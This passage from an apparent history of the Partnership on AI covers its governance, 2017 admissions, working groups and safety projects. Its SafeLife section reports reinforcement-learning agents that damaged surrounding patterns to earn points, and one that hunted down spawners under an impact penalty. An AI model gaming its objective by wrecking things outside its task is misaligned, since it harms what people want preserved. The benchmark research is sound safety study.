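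The argument from equal board seats is less convincing where the companies all want the same thing. Xconomy questioned in May 2017 how much influence civil-society groups would have on issues that conflicted with the companies' business interests. If decisions took a simple majority, half the board could block a bad recommendation, but the board could not make a company follow a good one. Equal seats also count for less when the companies can spare many more people for the work. Lyons acknowledged that civil-society groups faced "unique challenges" in doing work that was often voluntary, and said the Partnership was developing a program to support them.

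Another answer is that the Partnership only ever claimed to make recommendations. The founders said so on the first day, so nobody can fairly accuse them of breaking a promise to enforce anything. Voluntary agreements can also work. Markoff gave the example of technology companies agreeing in the 1990s on a standard way to encrypt online purchases. But nobody needed to force those companies because they all gained from safe online shopping, whereas a company that gives up a profitable product loses money while its rivals keep selling.

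The critics also feared that voluntary ethics would make laws seem unnecessary. De Laat found no sign that voluntary ethics had softened or delayed regulation. From mid-2018 Microsoft, IBM and Google said publicly that they would cooperate with regulators, and about ten of his 24 companies endorsed government regulation. However, most of those that endorsed it wanted it to focus on high-risk uses and stop short of bans, which is the mild regulation Ochigame expected them to favor. De Laat's evidence counts against the claim that the companies kept all regulation away, but they may still have tried to shape it.

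Civil-society groups also chose to join, and most of them stayed. Of the fourteen nonprofits that the Partnership on AI admitted in May 2017, eleven are still listed in its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The list includes the ACLU and the Media Lab, although Ochigame wanted the lab to leave the partnership. It also includes ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that joined to press for an approach based on human rights. ARTICLE 19 published *Governance with teeth* (2019), a report on how human rights could strengthen AI ethics initiatives, so a partner could evidently ask for more than voluntary ethics and remain a member.

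The list no longer includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International or Access Now. Access Now explained its departure publicly, but the lists don't include reasons for the other three departures. Amnesty and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported campaigns to ban facial recognition. The groups that stayed may have found the Partnership useful, or may have seen little harm in staying, so the numbers alone are not enough to judge whether it worked.

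The Partnership has since moved toward its critics on one point. For its tenth anniversary in 2026, it wrote that responsible AI requires "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept", and announced a public tracker and a yearly report. Organizations are invited to submit their progress, so taking part is still voluntary.

### How this view fits with displacement

O'Neil and Access Now worked on near-term harms and did not think they had gained anything, although on the displacement view near-term ethics gained the attention that existential risk lost. If O'Neil and Access Now were right, the companies put near-term ethics on the agenda without accepting any obligation to act on it.

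The two views also differ on the founders' motives. If the founders mainly wanted to satisfy regulators with promises that required nothing of them, superintelligence would have been an ideal subject, because no company was selling one. Mentioning fairness was riskier because it invited questions about existing products. The wish to avoid regulation therefore does not by itself explain why the agenda left out superintelligence.

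The views fit together if the founders thought that public fear would lead to regulation. According to Statt, Horvitz said that exaggerated talk about AI's threats had become an "echo chamber of anxiety" and was one factor that led him and his colleagues to start the Partnership. Among the launch reports, this comes closest to a founder stating the motive that the displacement view alleges, although Statt quoted only that phrase and paraphrased the rest. Statt then named possible government regulation as another concern. Horvitz had already warned with Fast that such worries could lead to regulation, so he could have wanted both to calm the public about superintelligence and to keep the rules for existing products voluntary.

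The two kinds of critic would still have asked for different remedies. Someone who believed in displacement would have wanted a pillar on long-term safety, while Access Now wanted binding limits, which a new pillar would not have supplied. The critics would also have had different expectations of how the companies would treat long-term researchers who asked to join. If the companies were trying to push existential risk aside, they had reason to exclude or ignore these researchers. If they mainly wanted to avoid binding rules, they could welcome researchers on any subject, as long as following their advice stayed voluntary.

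## Whether the admissions of 2017 changed the agenda

In 2017 the Partnership admitted several organizations that worked mainly on long-term AI risk. According to a later account of the Partnership's governance, every new partner needed the board's approval. The companies held half the board's votes, so they could probably have kept these organizations out. They didn't, which counts against the crudest form of the displacement view. But the board could have admitted long-term researchers and then ignored them. Whether the new partners made a difference depends partly on how much the Partnership had decided before they joined.

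### The trustees of January

On 27 January the Partnership announced that Apple had joined and that six people from outside the companies would become trustees, its name then for members of the governing board. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board for Partnership on AI* (2017) and other reports gave their backgrounds:

- Dario Amodei, a research scientist at OpenAI who had worked on AI safety at Google Brain;
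- Jason Furman, an economist who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers;
- Subbarao Kambhampati, the president of AAAI, the association of AI researchers;
- Deirdre Mulligan, who taught at Berkeley's School of Information and helped lead its center for law and technology;
- Carol Rose, executive director of the ACLU of Massachusetts;
- Eric Sears, a program officer at the MacArthur Foundation, a large charitable funder.

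The seats belonged to these six people, not to their organizations. Tom's Hardware's *Apple, OpenAI Join 'Partnership On AI' Consortium* reported that OpenAI had joined, but according to Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts*, the trustees' organizations were "not officially affiliated yet". Trustees could vote on the Partnership's overall direction, while partner organizations could send people to meetings and working groups but had no vote on the board. By May, OpenAI, the ACLU and AAAI had become partners, but Berkeley, the MacArthur Foundation and Furman's employer, the Peterson Institute, had not. Mulligan could therefore vote on the agenda even though her university was not a partner, while the Future of Humanity Institute, which became a partner in May, could not.

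Amodei was the only one of the six known for research on AI safety, but that may not be why he got the seat. Horvitz told Nextgov that the board had chosen the trustees for their expertise in civil rights, economics and open research. If the reporter paraphrased him accurately, Amodei was probably chosen for open research, since OpenAI had promised to share its work.

News reports from that week described the Partnership very differently. *Apple joins group devoted to keeping AI nice* (2017) called it an alliance "devoted to making sure smart machines don't turn against humanity". Nextgov took the new trustees as a sign that it was "uniquely concerned" with how AI could create or copy disparities between people.

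The trustees' own statements fit Nextgov's description better. Rose wanted the people who build AI to recognize that their choices are not neutral, and asked whether AI would serve "the 1% but not the 99%". In a statement for the Partnership on AI, she hoped to see AI enhance human rights and civil liberties instead of threatening them. Furman told Nextgov that the United States needed more AI because the country's productivity had grown too slowly, but that people would accept it only if they were getting "the positives and not the negatives". Sears mentioned civil rights, civil liberties and security.

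Rose also told Nextgov that she would leave if the Partnership turned out to be toothless. She, Furman and Sears were still on the board several years later. Amodei had left, and by then no board member came from an organization devoted mainly to long-term risk.

Fortune (2016) reported that the founders had always intended to bring in outsiders and were already talking to AAAI and the Allen Institute for AI by the launch. The partnership carried out that plan in January. Apple's arrival had given the companies a sixth seat, so the outsiders also received six instead of five. The plan had not settled who the outsiders would be, and the board gave one of their seats to a safety researcher.

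### The partners of May and October

On 16 May 2017 the Partnership on AI admitted 22 organizations. Eight were companies, including Intel, Sony and McKinsey, and fourteen were nonprofits. Two of the nonprofits, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, based in Cambridge, were research centers interested in the long-term future of AI. The other nonprofits included Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online.

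In October the Partnership on AI admitted another 21 organizations, only four of them companies. The new nonprofits included the Future of Life Institute, which had circulated the 2015 open letter, and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. They also included Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute, a research group on the social effects of AI that Kate Crawford had co-founded. Crawford had called hand-wringing about superintelligence a distraction a year earlier, so the October admissions included organizations from both sides of that argument.

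Readers can check the totals using Xconomy's list from May, which has separate entries for Google and DeepMind and so gives seven founding companies. The ACLU, AAAI and OpenAI bring the total to ten partners, the 22 newcomers to 32, and the October group to 53.

The table below groups the nonprofits by their main work in 2017. A long-term group is one concerned mainly with existential risk or with the safety of AI far more capable than the systems of the time. A rights or social-impact group is one that worked mainly on human rights, civil liberties, privacy, ethics or the effects of technology on society. Companies have their own row, regardless of their researchers' interests.

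| Type of partner | Before May | After May | After October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| Long-term groups | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Rights and social-impact groups | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Other nonprofits | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 32 | 53 |

The five long-term groups are OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Leverhulme Centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Life Institute. Two of them are doubtful:

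- OpenAI was trying to build very capable AI as well as make it safe. OpenAI described its work as "discovering and enacting the path to safe artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In March 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving it $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's director was to join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance.
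- The Leverhulme Centre studied the nature and effects of AI in general, including effects that people were already feeling.

DeepMind is the hardest company to classify. Its founders had written about the safety of much more advanced AI, and its researchers had worked on interruptible systems with the Future of Humanity Institute. But Google owned and funded it, and counting it with the nonprofits would hide that. Including DeepMind would bring the long-term total to six, while leaving out both doubtful nonprofits instead would reduce it to three.

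Four of the rights and social-impact groups are also debatable inclusions. UNICEF is mainly an aid agency, the Omidyar Network is a funder, and the Hastings Center and the Markkula Center work on ethics well beyond technology. Without them the total is 16, still far more than any reasonable count of long-term groups.

The long-term groups made up about 9 percent of the partners after May and again after October, while the share of rights and social-impact groups rose from 31 to 38 percent. These proportions partly reflect how many organizations of each kind existed. Few groups worked mainly on long-term AI risk in 2017, so the Partnership had recruited a large share of them, although neither list included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Many more organizations worked on human rights and technology policy.

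### What the new partners wanted

The Future of Humanity Institute said it would focus on the safety-critical pillar. Its parent institution, the Oxford Martin School, emphasized this focus more in *FHI joins leading tech firms in AI safety mission* (2017), saying that the researchers would study the safety and trustworthiness of AI tools that supplement or replace human decisions. Neither announcement used the word "existential", although existential risk was the institute's specialty.

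The Leverhulme Centre was equally restrained. Its director, Stephen Cave, told the University of Cambridge that a broad coalition was needed to manage AI's impact "for the good of all", and hoped for "new allies". At the center's opening seven months earlier, Stephen Hawking had said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued that the division between near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, so Cave may have been comfortable with the Partnership's broad wording.

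The Future of Life Institute seems to have given no reason for joining. *FLI October, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017) mentioned the Partnership only in a list of news coverage, by quoting the Partnership's press release. The institute did not list membership among its major accomplishments of the year, and in December it opened a grant competition for research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It was pursuing its main interest outside the Partnership and apparently did not expect much help from it.

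Most of the other newcomers that published their reasons for joining were interested in current or near-term social effects. Data & Society complained that AI was "surrounded by utopian dreaming and dystopian anxiety" and proposed "grounded research" that paid attention to how people used it. The complaint applies both to people who oversell AI and to those who predict disaster, so it may only partly reflect impatience with talk of superintelligence. Doteveryone, in *We’re joining the Partnership on AI*, looked forward to discussing how to make AI fairer, more transparent and more accountable. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Joins Leading Civil Society Groups, Academics and Companies* covers data ethics, transparency and privacy. It also reproduces the Partnership's revised list of best practices, including "containment", without commenting on that term.

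Apple's reasons were more commercial. Tom Gruber, who worked on Siri and held Apple's seat on the board, thought taking part would benefit "Apple, our customers, and the industry". He hoped to advance AI while protecting consumers' privacy and security, International Business Times reported.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is harder to classify. Its profile in the Partnership's membership list, *Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF)*, covers privacy, free speech, discrimination and users' control over AI, and mentions safety only "from a computer security perspective". But four months after joining, the EFF set out a fuller position for a committee of the British House of Lords.

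Eckersley, Gillula and Williams (2017), in *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation*, treated bias as the urgent problem. A system that predicts how well someone will do in education, for example, may lack information about that person's persistence or support at home. It may then use a postal code as a substitute, which is unfair to a hardworking student from a poor district. Eckersley and colleagues wanted lawmakers to consider requiring organizations to measure and report such biases when a system's decisions significantly affect people's lives.

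They called questions about sharing the planet with other kinds of intelligence "extremely speculative", and thought academic research and science fiction could address them more usefully than concrete policy. They also saw "some possibility" that drastically transformative AI would emerge within 10 to 30 years. If it did, insecure computers would become much more dangerous, so they recommended spending more on computer security immediately. This is a version of the common-ground argument, with computer security as the example instead of Amodei's household robot.

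The lead author, Peter Eckersley, was already interested in the subject. Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Peter Eckersley, Chief Computer Scientist, Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2015) records a conversation in which he discussed ways to reduce the risks of general AI. The table counts his employer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, as a rights group, which is correct for the organization but misleading about Eckersley, who would do much of its work at the Partnership.

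### The pillars before and after

The Partnership probably wrote the pillars after the January trustees arrived, so the closest text from before their arrival is the list of research areas from the launch. The company researchers had been discussing jobs before September 2016, so the heading on jobs that the pillars added does not necessarily reflect Furman's influence. Safety had also come up in the launch material, before Amodei had a seat. A trustee could have helped with the wording, but neither topic was new.

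The 23 Asilomar principles of January 2017 give a better idea of what the trustees could have written. AI researchers and others had agreed on them earlier that month at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute at Asilomar in California. Francesca Rossi, who represented IBM at the Partnership, attended, as did Bostrom, Musk and the ACLU's president. According to the institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), more than 1,200 AI researchers signed the principles, including leaders at DeepMind. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, admitted that the 2015 open letter had been worded "in vague terms". He thought the new principles had "real teeth" because they explicitly mentioned superintelligence, existential risk and machines that repeatedly improve themselves.

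(Tegmark and Rose wanted different kinds of teeth. For Tegmark it was enough that respected people named the danger, whereas Rose wanted the Partnership to have some effect.)

Xconomy noted in May that several of the pillars "hew closely" to the Asilomar principles. The Future of Life Institute divided those principles into near-term issues, such as privacy, transparency and value alignment, and longer-term issues related to superintelligence. The pillars have counterparts for the near-term issues but none on superintelligence. The safety pillar does call for systems "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people affected. Since the institute itself classed value alignment as near-term, the idea was evidently ordinary enough by then for the partnership to include it without taking a position on superintelligence.

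By the time the pillars came out, naming superintelligence was no longer eccentric. More than a thousand researchers had signed a set of principles that did so, and several people close to the Partnership had attended the meeting that produced them. But signing principles commits one person, while a pillar would have committed Amazon and Apple to work on the subject. At least one of the Partnership's co-chairs, Suleyman, was willing to take up a contentious subject in his own name and leave it off the Partnership's agenda. In 2017 he and more than 130 other leaders of AI companies signed an open letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons, though the Partnership had no pillar on warfare.

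It is easier to test whether the May and October admissions changed the agenda, because the pillars existed by then. The Future of Humanity Institute quoted the main sentence of the safety pillar when it joined, and Lyons repeated the same sentence to Congress in April 2018, after all 43 new partners had joined. By then the unexplained seventh pillar was gone, and nobody had added one on long-term safety.

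Lyons's text differs slightly from the later copy of the Partnership on AI's website. Her safety pillar lacks the promise to study "safety-critical application areas", perhaps because she was condensing. Her fairness pillar has an extra sentence about how biased systems can unfairly exclude groups of people from financial services, jobs and education. The rights groups might have asked for that sentence. But the website copy could preserve either older or newer wording, so it is unclear whether somebody added the sentence after the groups joined or removed it later.

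### The Chicago retreat and the four initiatives

When the Partnership welcomed the 22 newcomers in May, it also announced four initiatives:

- working groups to research and write best practices for particular topics and industries;
- a fellowship for people at nonprofits who wanted to work on AI and society;
- a prize for the best paper on "AI, People, and Society", open to several conferences;
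- a series of "AI Grand Challenges" to encourage ambitious work on pressing social problems.

The board chose these initiatives at its two-day retreat in Chicago, before the new partners joined, so the May admissions cannot have caused them, though the January trustees could have. Rose or Sears might have proposed the fellowship for civil-society groups, since such groups rarely have researchers to spare, but the announcement does not identify who suggested it.

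None of the four initiatives was specifically about long-term safety. The Partnership used the word "long-term" for the Grand Challenges, but it was referring to "social and societal issues". A working group or a prize could have covered the control of advanced AI, but the Partnership neither proposed this nor ruled it out in its announcement.

The board invited three outside guests to Chicago. James Manyika directed the McKinsey Global Institute, which studied the effect of automation on jobs. The journalist Julia Angwin had led an investigation of racial bias in software that courts used to predict reoffending. Sendhil Mullainathan, a Harvard economist, had co-written a paper showing that different definitions of fairness in such risk scores can conflict. The guests' expertise closely matched the labor and fairness pillars, and none of them was known for work on long-term safety.

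Amodei, Horvitz and Rossi were already on the board and knew the long-term arguments well, so the organizers may have felt less need to invite an outsider on that subject. But the board also included a civil-liberties lawyer and an economist, and the organizers still invited guests on bias and jobs. The guest list is therefore modest evidence that, in the spring of 2017, the board was more eager to learn about near-term ethics than about long-term safety.

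### From Berlin to three working groups

In October the Partnership appointed Terah Lyons, who had led work on AI policy in the Obama White House, as its first executive director. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director* quoted an essay in which she worried about algorithms trained on poor data, harm to already marginalized people, and the use of AI in insurance and criminal justice. She wrote that society was still bad at measuring what such systems do. None of the quoted passages concerns machines more capable than people.

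In announcing her appointment and the 21 new partners, the Partnership said it would next form a steering committee, set priorities within each pillar and establish working groups. Representatives of the partners and the board met in Berlin the following week.

This was the partners' first meeting to decide on research themes, and it gave the newcomers their best chance to influence the agenda. In *The Partnership on AI* (2018), Heer, who represented the Association for Computing Machinery, described "wide-ranging discussions" organized around the six pillars. The Partnership then surveyed its members. The meeting and the surveys led to working groups on three subjects: safety-critical AI; fair, transparent and accountable AI; and AI, labor and the economy. Partners could choose which groups to join, and by April 2018 they had supplied more than 120 people to them.

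The partners therefore had a say in which pillars came first, but they chose from a list the Partnership had written before most of them joined. Anyone who wanted to discuss superintelligence in Berlin would have had to raise it under "safety-critical AI", alongside people interested in hospitals and cars.

The survey results do not seem to be public, so it is unclear how many partners asked for a safety group or what they wanted it to do. Only five of the 53 partners were long-term groups, too few to win a place for safety on their own. This suggests that many companies or rights groups also supported it, unless the staff or the board overrode the results. Safety was easy for them to support, since carmakers' suppliers, hospital software firms and consumer advocates all had reasons to care about it.

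Although rights organizations were the largest block of partners by October, none of the first three working groups went to the pillar on social influences, which covered privacy, democracy, criminal justice and human rights. The organizations may have expected the fairness group to deal with much of this, and its members did include civil liberties and human rights in its charter.

The clearest effect of the admissions is on who ran the work. Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters* names two co-chairs for each group:

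| Working group | Co-chairs' organizations |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical AI | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Microsoft |
| Fair, transparent and accountable AI | Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, DeepMind |
| AI, labor and the economy | Centre for Internet and Society (India), McKinsey |

Four of the six organizations had joined in 2017, so the founding companies were not directing the groups by themselves. But none of the six was a long-term organization by the rule used for the count. Even the safety group had a co-chair from a digital-rights organization. The Future of Humanity Institute had chosen that pillar five months before Berlin, and Russell's center had since joined, but they may not have wanted to co-chair the group, which would have taken time from research.

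The co-chair from the Electronic Frontier Foundation was Peter Eckersley, so the choice was less dismissive of long-term safety than the table suggests. His group was the last of the three to start and first met in May 2018. Partnership on AI's *“Safety-Critical AI” Working Group launches in San Francisco* then distinguished "urgent short-term questions" from "the longer-term need for social and technical foundations" for safe AI tools in the future, whereas the safety pillar had not mentioned a longer-term need.

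The Partnership had planned working groups before Eckersley's employer joined, and a safety group might have existed without any of the 2017 partners. The wording about the longer term is more likely to reflect the people who joined that year, though Eckersley's co-chair, Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft, or the staff could have written it. Later in 2018 the Partnership hired Eckersley, who took both near-term bias and the risks of general AI seriously, as its first director of research. This gave him a larger part in deciding what the staff worked on.

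## What the Partnership did about safety, and how it compares with its other work

The staff and working groups had to turn the pillars into projects, and the projects they chose are better evidence of the Partnership's priorities than a few sentences on a website. If the displacement view is right, they should have done little work on safety, and only on systems already in use. If the common-ground view is right, they should have done practical research that is useful in both the near and the long term. Critics of self-regulation would ask whether any of the work required a company to do anything.

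### Three charters

The Partnership on AI published the charters of its first three working groups on 1 August 2018, when the groups had more than 150 members. Eckersley and Kapoor led the work on safety. Edward Felten of Princeton and Verity Harding of DeepMind led the work on fairness, and Elonnai Hickok of India's Centre for Internet and Society and Michael Chui of McKinsey led the work on labor.

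The safety group kept the distinction from its launch in its charter, calling safety both "an urgent short-term question" and "a pressing longer-term question". The short-term question was how to make AI behave safely in fields such as medicine, transportation and computer security, where conditions are uncertain and someone may attack the system. The longer-term question was what people would need "as technologies become more capable across various domains". By the rule used earlier to sort the pillars, this comes closer to describing future systems than anything in the safety or collaboration pillar. But "more capable" could just mean a better diagnostic program, and the group did not mention superintelligence or systems that resist correction.

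The group also asked practical questions that the pillar didn't cover: how designers choose the constraints and values they build into a system, how to measure whether the result is safe, and whether certification could help. The group's list of possible products included benchmarks, test environments and contests.

When the Partnership on AI announced the charters, it summarized this one as "focusing on the deployment of AI in safety-critical environments". The summary left out the longer-term question, so anyone who read only the announcement would have thought the group was working on AI used in places like hospitals and cars.

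The fairness group had 70 representatives, according to Partnership on AI's *“Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI” Working Group launches in London*. Heer, a member, described four projects that came out of its first meeting: introductory papers on fairness, transparency and accountability; case studies; contests; and advice on involving underrepresented communities. According to Partnership on AI's *“AI, Labor, and the Economy” Working Group launches in New York City*, the labor group drew on more than 25 organizations and wanted AI's benefits to be "broadly distributed". Neither description separates short-term from long-term questions, although the labor group was clearly preparing for changes that mostly had not happened yet.

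### SafeLife

In December 2019 the Partnership released SafeLife, a simulated world for testing whether an AI system can do a job without damaging things nearby. Wainwright and Eckersley (*SafeLife 1.0*, 2019) designed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as many points as possible. It tests for the same problem that the household robot had with the vase.

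SafeLife takes place on a grid of cells, each of them alive or dead. It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which the next state of a cell depends on its eight neighbors:

- A dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes alive.
- A living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbors dies.
- Every other cell stays as it was.

These rules produce some patterns that never change, some that oscillate, and others that grow or collapse when disturbed. The agent moves around the grid one cell at a time and can create or remove life in the cells next to it. It earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal area, one for each red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. It loses the points if its work comes undone.

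Green patterns often lie next to the goals or are intertwined with them. They earn no points, so an agent trained to maximize points has no incentive to avoid damaging them. Wainwright and Eckersley wanted to know whether an agent could learn to be careful without being told what to protect, so they did not subtract points for damaging green cells. They could easily have done so, but it would have been the same quick fix as a penalty for a broken vase.

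Wainwright and Eckersley measured the damage by comparing the final board with the board as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Some boards contain "spawners", which keep producing random yellow cells, so the same board can develop in different ways even without the agent. They therefore let each board run for another 1,000 steps, once after the agent had acted and once without the agent, and averaged where cells of each color appeared.

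They then calculated the smallest total penalty for rearranging one average into the other. Moving one cell's worth a distance of *k* squares adds tanh(*k*/5) to the penalty, which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, and never reaches 1. Adding or removing a cell adds exactly 1. A green pattern that has shifted slightly therefore counts as minor damage, while one that has vanished counts in full. Finally, they divided the total by the largest value possible for that board. An agent that harmed nothing would score zero on a board without spawners.

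Wainwright and Eckersley used this measure only for testing. For training they tried a much cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. They trained some agents with the penalty and some without, then ran them ten times on each of 100 fixed boards per task. The table gives averages.

| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Goals achieved | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
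| Build patterns, no spawners | None | 48% | 35% |
| Build patterns, no spawners | 1.0 | 42% | 21% |
| Remove patterns, no spawners | None | 76% | 27% |
| Remove patterns, no spawners | 1.0 | 70% | 19% |
| Build patterns, with spawners | None | 48% | 27% |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 1.0 | 29% | 23% |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | None | 76% | 28% |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 1.0 | 29% | 10% |
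| Reach the exit | None | 64% | 62% |
| Reach the exit | 0.1 | 7% | 65% |

Without the penalty, the agents completed their tasks but damaged their surroundings. Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife* explained that one agent had learned to remove red cells the easiest way, by disrupting everything around it. On boards without spawners, the penalty reduced the damage by roughly a third. The agents scored only a few points lower, though they worked more slowly.

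With spawners, the penalty backfired. Every new yellow cell counted as a change from the start, so the agent hunted down the spawners to stop them. When Wainwright and Eckersley set the penalty at 0.5 on the removal task, damage to the yellow patterns rose from 9 percent, about what chance alone would produce, to 91 percent. Amodei and colleagues had predicted in 2016 that a robot with this kind of penalty would try to prevent all change, and SafeLife gave a clear demonstration. (Wainwright and Eckersley had not expected the penalty to work on changing boards either.)

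Results varied widely from board to board, and each figure seems to come from a single trained agent. The smaller differences in the table may therefore not mean much, but the destruction of the yellow patterns is too large to dismiss.

In October 2020 the Partnership added a public leaderboard, where researchers could compare their agents and people could play the same boards. People did far better than the agents. Wainwright (2020) expressed the common-ground view in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, writing that side effects had "both short and long-term implications".

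Other researchers used SafeLife within a year. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning*, or *SARL* (2020), used SafeLife's damage signal to train a separate "virtual safety agent" that could carry over to new tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested one of the methods Wainwright and Eckersley had recommended, in which an agent also tries to preserve its ability to earn a second, unrelated reward. SafeLife was a harder and more realistic test than earlier test worlds, which had only a handful of preset boards with one possible side effect each.

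The Partnership itself seems to have stopped there. Wainwright and Eckersley had hoped to extend SafeLife to safe exploration and distributional shift, which would have covered three of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But the project's page, Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, lists only two posts, and the later one is about the leaderboard. By then Eckersley was an independent researcher. The project may have depended on two people and ended when one of them left, although the Partnership gave no reason.

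The agents were small networks without memory, and their scores do not show what AI can do now. SafeLife is evidence against a strong version of the displacement view, because an organization determined to avoid long-term safety is unlikely to have made Eckersley its research director and let him work on one of the field's standard problems. It is much weaker evidence that the companies cared about long-term safety, since the Partnership's staff did the work and it required nothing of the members.

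### Publication norms and the AI Incident Database

The safety program's next projects dealt with the conduct of people who build AI. In its 2021 white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, the Partnership made six recommendations for anticipating harm before researchers publish their work. An editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence* endorsed them, and Meta cited the paper when it released the large language model OPT-175B. In 2022 the Partnership worked with the Canadian research organization CIFAR and the Ada Lovelace Institute on a report about ethics reviews at machine-learning conferences.

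Decisions about what to publish matter for both near-term ethics and long-term safety. A researcher might withhold a method because criminals could use it immediately, or because it would help somebody build a dangerous system years later. Meta's citation is one of the few documented cases in which a partner consulted the Partnership's advice before releasing a product. Meta released the model, and the citation does not show that the advice changed anything.

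The program also supported the launch of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Engineers can learn from such records, as they do in aviation. But the database can include only what has already happened, so it is useful for near-term ethics and much less useful for preventing a catastrophe from which people could not recover.

The Partnership said the program's purpose was to anticipate risks "in both the near and long term". It gave medicine, finance, transportation and social media as examples of risky fields.

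### Fairness and labor by comparison

The Partnership's best-known early work on fairness was its 2019 report on the risk-assessment software that American courts use. The report grew out of the same dispute over pretrial detention that had troubled Ochigame. The Partnership's *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020) called the tools immature and said that courts should meet baseline requirements before continuing to use them. The Partnership also quoted a Bloomberg writer who highlighted a different finding, that judges and parole boards often had inadequate rules for how much weight to give a score.

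The criminal-justice report made recommendations to officials about a product they already had. SafeLife, which came out the same year, gave researchers a way to study a problem and did not require any company to respond.

The working group on labor produced case studies of organizations adopting AI. The preface to Partnership on AI's *AI, Labor, and Economy Case Studies Compendium* warns readers not to attribute its contents to any member of the group or to the Partnership as a whole. According to Partnership on AI's *AI, Labor, and the Economy*, a steering committee of 23 people began work in 2020 on sharing AI's economic benefits, and the labor program published a research agenda in May 2021.

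Below is a count of the main publications and tools that the Partnership produced on each of the three subjects by the end of 2022, as one way to compare them. It leaves out blog posts, technical articles by individual staff members, and the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership supported but did not create alone.

| Subject | Main publications and tools | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | SafeLife; *Managing the Risks of AI Research*; the report on conference ethics reviews | 3 |
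| Fairness and transparency | The criminal-justice report; the paper against PATTERN; ABOUT ML, a project on documenting AI systems | 3 |
| Labor | The case studies; the 2021 research agenda | 2 |

By this count, safety did as well as fairness, but the totals are small and depend on how the work is categorized. For example, the Partnership lists its research on explainable AI under the safety program, although its founders had put explanation in the fairness pillar. Counting staff members' articles would probably favor fairness, since two of the four lines of in-house research Lyons described for 2019 were about fairness and only one was about safety.

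Lyons's letter is a better guide to what the Partnership considered important. Her four "signature" projects of 2019 were the criminal-justice report, ABOUT ML, a committee on manipulated media, and advice on visas for AI researchers. The letter links to SafeLife in its sentence on in-house research but doesn't name it. The five areas of work she listed for 2020 were algorithmic decisions, documentation, the media, labor, and "benchmarking for responsible and safe AI". Her examples of benchmarking were detecting fake videos and resisting inputs designed to fool a system. None of the three planned fellowships was about safety.

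Spending on safety is harder to compare with spending on other work, because Lyons divided the 2019 spending among fundraising, programs and general operations, without separating safety from fairness or labor. The Partnership's revenue was $10.53 million in 2018 and a projected $8.14 million in 2019. Lyons also reported 21 new staff members but did not say which programs they joined.

In its first years, the Partnership ran a small safety program alongside a more prominent set of projects on AI's current social effects. This matches the balance Dietterich and Horvitz recommended in 2015. It also fits a mild displacement view, in which long-term safety was permitted but given low priority. Lyons wrote that the six pillars represented "the complete spectrum of projects we may undertake", so staff who wanted to study much more capable systems had to fit the work under one of them.

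### Guidance for foundation models

The balance changed after companies began releasing foundation models, which learn from huge datasets and can perform many tasks. In December 2022 the Partnership formed a steering committee for its safety program. Its members came from organizations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta and the ACLU, according to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*. On 24 October 2023, a week before the British government's summit on AI safety, the Partnership on AI (2023) released its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for public comment.

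Partnership on AI's *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* (2023) recommends different levels of care depending on what a model can do and how developers release it. The recommendations cover models "from existing to frontier" and call for a cautious rollout of frontier models, which are the most advanced. The guidance also warns against treating a model's size or generality as the only sign of danger.

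The safety pillar had tied the Partnership's work to particular applications. Nobody knows all of a foundation model's applications in advance, so its developers have to think about the model itself. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who sat on the safety committee, supported the guidance partly because it covered models "not yet tied to any particular use cases" that would clearly trigger regulation. But she also wanted updated laws on the harms that automated systems were already causing.

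Madhulika Srikumar, who led the Partnership's safety work, said the guidance "bridges different outlooks on risks among the AI scientific and ethics communities". Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to it, as did the Centre for the Governance of AI, which researches risks from advanced systems. Horvitz and Rossi both endorsed the guidance. This was the cooperation that supporters of the common-ground view had hoped for in 2016, though it was mostly on rules for releasing models and hardly at all on shared engineering.

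The guidance was voluntary, like everything else the Partnership produced, and the Partnership intended it "to complement, not replace regulatory approaches". The expanded version, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), added recommendations for companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them, because public commenters had pointed out that the original developer is only one of several parties who can prevent harm.

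### From "Safety-Critical AI" to "AI Safety"

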